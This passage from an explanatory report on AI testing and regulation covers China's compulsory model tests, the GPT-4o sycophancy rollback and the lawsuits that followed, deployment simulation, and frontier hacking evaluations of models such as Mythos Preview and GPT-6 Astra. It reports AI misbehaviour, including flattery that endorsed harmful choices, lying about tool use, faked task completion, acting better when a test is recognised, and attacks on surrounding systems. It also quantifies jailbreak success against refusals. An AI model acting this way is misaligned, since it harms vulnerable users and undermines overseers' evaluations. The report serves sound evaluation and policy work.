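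The compulsory test has not crippled the Chinese industry, though some feared it would. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 as having placed Chinese models at the global frontier, a year and a half after the Measures took effect. The rules may still have slowed companies and cost them money, but did not stop them from catching up.

A more serious objection is that companies can prepare for the test. They write the questions, mark the answers and may use test questions to improve the model before testing it again, as the national standard suggests. A model can then learn to handle familiar wording but fail when a user phrases the same request differently. Monthly updates help a little. The Wall Street Journal says companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions, which would be harder for a model to memorize than 2,000.

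The marking may also be unreliable. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied whether automated judges can cope with Chinese ways of disguising a request, such as mixing languages. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which uses the same list of 31 risks, adds that realistic Chinese examples of indirect attacks are still scarce. Companies could reduce these problems if the CAC kept a secret set of questions and published each model's score on it.

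The test also has a gap, because it applies only to public services in mainland China, and many Chinese companies release open-weight models that anyone can download. A company abroad can run such a model without filing anything. The download includes restrictions learned in training but not the original provider's filters. Liu and colleagues found the different treatment of China even among open-weight models. Users in other countries may therefore get the political restrictions but only some of the protection.

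The pass marks also do not cover the most dangerous abilities. In 2024 TC260 told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and the national standard does not repeat the warning, so a model could pass with a perfect score and still be very good at breaking into computers.

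### What is known about harm

There is plenty of evidence about the process, including 1,245 filings and millions of deleted posts, but no good evidence about its outcomes. Like recalls of medical devices, a large number of deletions can be a good or a bad sign. Many of the posts came from people who used AI to impersonate celebrities or invent disasters, and testing a chatbot before launch may do little to stop them.

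The CAC could use complaints to check whether the test measures the right things. The Measures already require every provider to accept and answer complaints, so the CAC could collect the numbers, adjust them for how much people use each service, and see whether models with higher test scores receive fewer complaints about harmful answers. A before-and-after comparison would be harder because few people used chatbots before August 2023, and mainland China, like the EU, has no region without the rules to serve as a comparison.

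## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a chatbot that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it started to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. OpenAI did not have to pass a government test like the Chinese one, but it had run several tests of its own and judged the results good enough to go ahead. It explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

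### What changed in training

OpenAI makes an update by training an existing model further. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, during reinforcement learning, it answers prompts, receives a score for each answer, and becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

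The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback from users, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

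An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user:

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Score with weights of 80% and 20% | Score with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Training favours the honest answer under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, although the answers themselves are the same. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may enjoy praise for a business plan today and regret it a year later, but a thumbs-up records only the initial enjoyment.

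### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked each update in four main ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
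| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

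OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some experts had vague misgivings about it. It released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since somebody will dislike the tone of almost any new version, and a company that let every such complaint block a release would rarely release anything. But a delay would have done little harm, because users already had a working version of GPT-4o.

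The user trial was also a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up data both to train the model and, along with other measures, to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that counts approval, whether or not its answers are any better.

### Four days in use

Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them. According to OpenAI, the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

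OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A company can reverse an update to a chatbot on its own servers much faster than it can recall a car. In this case, post-market monitoring worked within days. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a short release could reach far more people than the trial had. Nobody has counted how many users the update harmed.

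*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It says this was already happening before the update, which made it much worse. If that is right, removing the update made ChatGPT less sycophantic but did not make it safe for everyone.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would do so even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. This second promise is the most important change, because it could have allowed the testers' doubts to stop the April update. The company also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to offer users a choice of personalities.

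OpenAI's remaining promises were about disclosure. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes included too little information about the changes. It publishes system cards for big launches, but a smaller update could change the product for hundreds of millions of people without a comparable report. OpenAI now said that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and that it would describe the known limitations of smaller updates too.

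All of this is evidence about process, and OpenAI still decides for itself whether a tester's doubts are serious enough. But the two accounts are unusually frank. Without them, outsiders would know that the chatbot had flattered people but not that its testers had had doubts.

### The lawsuits

People who believe that ChatGPT harmed them or killed a relative have sued OpenAI. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped a first set of California lawsuits into one proceeding so that a single court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned.

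The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that has brought many of the suits, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o. They are not mainly about the four days in April; in one case, a man killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the update.

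The suits use ordinary product law. For example, the plaintiffs in the case of the teenager Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT is a defective product and that strict liability applies, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under strict liability, a maker pays for the harm its defective product causes, even if the maker was careful. Other claims allege negligence, which requires the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI was careless.

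The number of cases has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel. The cases also cover a wider range of harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive.

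OpenAI denies responsibility. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has failed to stop at least one suit, brought by a family over the murder-suicide (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In mid-October 2026, more cases were still expected to join the California proceeding.

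Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice. OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy may help plaintiffs argue that its testing was inadequate. It helps them less with causation, because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger, and a court has to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. The attorneys general may have an easier task, because a company can mislead consumers about safety even if nobody can prove that its product caused a particular death.

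Liability has worked more slowly than monitoring. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days, while lawsuits over GPT-4o were still pending a year and a half later. The suits may still make AI companies test more carefully, but they could also make companies less willing to publish frank accounts of their mistakes, because lawyers can quote them in court.

### Why tests miss such failures

Before release, OpenAI mostly looked for harm by malicious users, but the people most at risk from the April update were ordinary users who wanted support. The company said it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Tests can therefore become too narrow when people start to use a product differently.

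Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results before release and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as the models without the fault. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, whose friendlier personality came with worse advice while its test scores stayed good.

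Test prompts are also often unlike real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used collections of harmful requests with 9,089 messages people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. The test prompts may still resemble what attackers write, but they are a poor guide to how a model treats someone who is lonely or wants praise for a bad idea.

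The third problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured it in GPT-5.2, one of GPT-4o's successors, by asking the model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as a question in the style of an exam.

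A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so without being asked, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested. They found such remarks in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from tests for deception and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate its safety.

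Evaluation awareness probably did not matter much in the GPT-4o case. The A/B test used real users' ordinary requests, so the model had few clues that it was being tested. The test still missed the problem because OpenAI measured what users liked and did not check whether the answers were good for them. More realistic tests would not have helped without a better measure.

### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

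Suppose a developer does measure the right thing, runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The calculation that showed how many miles a driverless car needs without a death also gives an upper bound on this rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Here n is the number of tests and p is the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests it is 0.3%. If the chatbot then had 100 million conversations, the clean result would be compatible with as many as:

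100,000,000 × 0.3% = 300,000 failures

The real number could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests do not show that. Kaur calculated how likely a standard set of 520 harmful requests is to miss failures of different frequencies, and how many tests would be enough:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | Tests needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
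| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

So a few hundred tests are enough to detect common failures but nearly useless for detecting very rare ones. Comparing two versions of a model takes more tests. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had halved a failure rate of 1%.

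These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. Developers tend to write many versions of the same request, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. If 1,000 prompts consist of 40 groups of 25, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction is to divide by:

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

The 1,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. As Kaur points out, a perfect score on prompts unlike those in real use puts no upper bound on the failure rate in real use, unless there is some reason to think performance on the two is linked.

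Skilled testers can avoid part of this problem. Suppose an expert who tries for a day makes 90% of unsafe models misbehave, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert then fails with a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. In Kaur's framework, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But the expert's whole day counts as one test, however many prompts it involves, and someone has to measure how often the expert succeeds against models whose faults are already known.

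The withdrawn version of GPT-4o is well suited to checking OpenAI's methods for detecting sycophancy. Any test or tester meant to detect it should be able to distinguish that version from the one before it.

A small sample does not explain why the April update passed its tests. If one answer in 20 had been badly sycophantic, a reviewer looking for flattery in 100 random answers would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one such answer. The 3/n rule matters for rarer failures, such as encouraging a delusion, which may appear once in tens of thousands of answers and still affect many people.

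### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

In July 2026 Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which addresses several of these problems. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next answer. A separate model searches the answers for new kinds of bad behaviour, and others count how often each known kind occurs. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real answers to see whether they forecast the rates correctly.

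The prompts are realistic by design, and the sample can be very large. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

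The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but they did not look at the results until the next day, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit. They applied the method to the three earlier models in retrospect.

#### Getting the direction right

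The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared their simulation method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine of the 20 categories. Over three successive releases, behaviours in these nine categories became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

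The gap between simulation and the older tests is smaller than it looks. In three of the older tests' six misses, both models had a perfect score on extremism, so the tests predicted no direction of change. With small changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes concerned GPT-5.4, and of those simulation got all four right and the older tests got two.

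#### Getting the rate right

Predicting how often a behaviour will occur is harder. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method was good at separating common behaviours from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, some forecasts were almost exact and others were far off:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
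|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute this error and most of their other large ones to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools responded. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

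They also compared the forecasts with the assumption that behaviour would not change from GPT-5.2. Simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories but was not more accurate overall. It was better in eight of the 11 categories where behaviour changed a lot, but in only three of the nine where behaviour stayed much the same. This is a weakness because a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

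Simulation predicted rates somewhat better than the older tests, but the evidence is thin. The forecasts made before the release were not significantly better (p = 0.13). The final comparison gives p = 0.047, but the researchers made it after seeing the results and correcting mistakes in the data, and they say it should not count as confirmation.

#### Finding new behaviours and testing agents

The search for new behaviours has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed this behaviour before the model's release. This is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, does not show how many others the search would miss.

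The simulation also made the model less likely to detect that it was being tested. On all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are harder to simulate because an unreleased model with access to real systems could do damage. The researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had enough background information, such as a copy of the original code, a model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one was right only about half the time.

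Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. With 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the researchers' predictions of which of two models would behave worse were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent evaluator could therefore roughly check some of a company's forecasts without seeing its users' private conversations.

### From answers to people

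If OpenAI had simulated the April update in this way, it would have seen how the new version answered people who wanted personal advice. If it had told a model to look for flattery, it would probably have found a sharp increase. But if it had searched only for new kinds of misbehaviour, it might have missed the sycophancy, because GPT-4o already flattered people before the update made it do so more.

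The problem does not seem to have gone away. A year after OpenAI promised to take such behaviour more seriously, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in harmful ways about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation did not predict the rise. Some of the increase may be due to changes in what people asked, since rates also varied from week to week with the same model. The behaviour remained rare, at about one answer in 3,000, so a test of 1,000 random conversations would have a 73% chance of containing no case of it.

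Even a perfect forecast would only predict how often the model gives a certain kind of answer. Thirty-two harmful answers per 100,000 could mean many people in serious trouble or hardly any, depending on who receives them and what those people do next. The study looked at single answers, whereas dependence on a chatbot may develop over months. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and anyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

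OpenAI could learn more about harm from the A/B tests it already runs. It could follow users of the old and new versions for several months, with their consent, and ask how they are sleeping, whether they see their friends less, and whether they regret any decision they made on the chatbot's advice. The Swedish mammography trial compared patients in a similar way. A trial of chatbot users would be too small to detect a change in suicides, so investigators would still have to examine those cases individually. The court proceedings may provide some of the evidence.

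## Claude Mythos Preview and government testing of frontier models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their systems. The decision to hold back a finished model contrasts with the GPT-4o update a year earlier, which OpenAI's tests had not stopped. No regulator had to approve Anthropic's decision. Governments have since organised more tests of their own, which are voluntary for developers.

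### From a test result to a release decision

A company's safety framework sets thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. If tests show that a model has one of these abilities, the company must add certain safeguards, and senior staff then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern closely. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends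 the safeguards, and top management makes the decision.

"Sufficiently" has no numerical definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 update, approved of the kinds of safeguards against misuse but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also said that the Critical threshold for hacking, which OpenAI's models reached about 16 months later, sounded extremely high.

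Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in much the same way. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

By early 2026 the tests were no longer conclusive. Anthropic (2026) concluded on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which relies less on thresholds and more on published estimates of risk. The table compares the policy, as amended up to May 2026, with OpenAI's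 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its released models, and a published roadmap of safety goals | High and Critical thresholds that trigger safeguards |
| Who checks | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review and approves the reviewers | The internal Safety Advisory Group |
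| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic may pause, but no longer promises to do so whatever its competitors do | No release at High or Critical, and limits on development at Critical |

Anthropic's version gives outsiders a larger role, while OpenAI's is clearer about what should happen after a bad result. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

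### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's main argument for removing the pause commitment was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead". By this reasoning, if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies will release the same dangerous models a little later.

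This argument applies to almost any safety measure that takes time or money, though it has some force. Anthropic also knew about competition in 2023. The promise mattered only if Anthropic kept it when doing so became expensive, and the company withdrew it before it led to a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers see this as a broken commitment, and that some now doubt all such promises by AI companies.

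In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is. The change makes the policy more honest, because outsiders no longer have to guess whether Anthropic would stop. It also means that any guarantee of a pause would have to come from law.

### Release to defenders only

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, provided independent evidence by testing the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

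Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the true rate on that network could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%. The network was also small and weakly defended, so the result showed that the model could carry out a long attack, but not that it could break into a well-defended network such as a bank's.

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. It committed $100 million in usage credits so partners and other participants could scan their code without paying the full price.

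In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The evidence was therefore stronger for the ability that helps attackers most, since defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers also need to exploit them. Working exploits also help defenders, though, by showing which of many flaws to fix first.

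On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, so a user who asks for risky help may still get an answer, but from a model that can do less damage. The safeguards work only if they detect the request, and an attacker may try to avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

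### What nine weeks achieved

The public waited 63 days for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. During that time, partners could repair their software and Anthropic could improve its safeguards.

It is hard to say how much the partners repaired. At the start of the project, Anthropic reported that the model had already found "thousands" of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. That figure doesn't count fixes, and it predates the partners' work, so it cannot measure what they achieved in the nine weeks. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and persuade users to install it. Once disclosure is safe, Anthropic could make the benefit measurable by publishing when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it.

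Holding back the best models probably gives defenders a head start of months rather than years, because competitors catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level to Claude Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Institute also found that the lag in hacking ability for models that anyone can download had become shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though it warned that these models might not soon match the latest jump.

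If Mythos Preview brought the ability to exploit flaws seven months early, as Epoch AI estimates, nine weeks of restricted access gave defenders back roughly two of those months. Organisations outside the project, such as small hospitals, also got the extra time but had no access to the model.

The delay was probably still worthwhile, because the public had only a short wait and fixing even a few serious flaws in widely used software can protect many people. But nobody has shown that the delay prevented any attacks.

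### Executive Order 14409

A week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed an order that could make something like Project Glasswing routine (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' hacking ability and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has reached that level, but must first consult other officials, including the national cyber director.

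Developers who want to take part can ask for this decision while still working on a model. If the model qualifies, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, which may include covered models.

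The government cannot use this procedure to stop a release, because section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered access for one weekend would still comply with the order's text.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, says a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for hackers.

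*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to see why the public should not know how long a review lasts or which developers have agreed to take part.

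The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the head of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, because access to a covered model is valuable and the order does not specify who should get it. Both proposals seem sensible. The centres already handle secret work and do not depend on AI companies for money, though another assessor would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days.

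The administration has not always relied on cooperation. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company may therefore be ordered to withdraw a model without having had a published standard to meet.

### British tests of American models

Britain has no power to make American companies submit their models either. The US government asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute before release, but has since reversed this, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report appeared on 11 October, and neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented on it.

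There may be security reasons for American officials to see a model first. But the British tests inform the public in a way that the American ones do not, because the Institute publishes many of its results. Without those results, the public would depend mostly on the companies' own accounts and on testers the companies hire.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the AI Security Institute published on 1 December, reports results from Zero Energy, the Institute's hardest simulated network. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).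 OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. A member of the public who asked the released version to do the same would face refusals and monitoring. Still, the results without safeguards indicate what someone could do with a stolen copy or by getting around the safeguards.

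Twelve successes in 12 independent attempts imply a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, by the same kind of calculation as for a run of clean tests. But all 12 attempts were on one network, and others may be harder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, found less complete success on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

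Even so, progress since April has been very fast. In eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten attempts on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a strong one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design of the harder networks, told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

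OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three months before the Institute published its report, so the public could not use the report to judge the release when it happened.

### What the "Critical" rating required

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking, Critical, and the Institute considers its own results consistent with that rating for both models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

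The rating does not forbid a release. OpenAI published its steps over four weeks, first in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical and pauses internal work on it that lacks stricter security |
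| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI did several things well. It treated an unclear result as a reason for caution, and it announced the problem before it had a solution. It also paused some of its most valuable training, which weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. But the pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest training run restarted before the end of the month, so this was a much easier test of that claim than a year-long pause would be.

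The framework required safeguards against two dangers: people who misuse the model, and a model that takes harmful actions by itself. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

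1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Filters and account monitoring should stop some of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI has not published how often attacks get past all these safeguards, which is the most important number for deciding whether the risk is low enough.

The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. However, the AI Security Institute reported in September that Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the tests used different situations. OpenAI had designed its test around a failure it knew about and had worked to prevent, which makes the good result less surprising and the Institute's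 result more worrying. Astra may also have behaved better in either test because it recognised that it was being evaluated.

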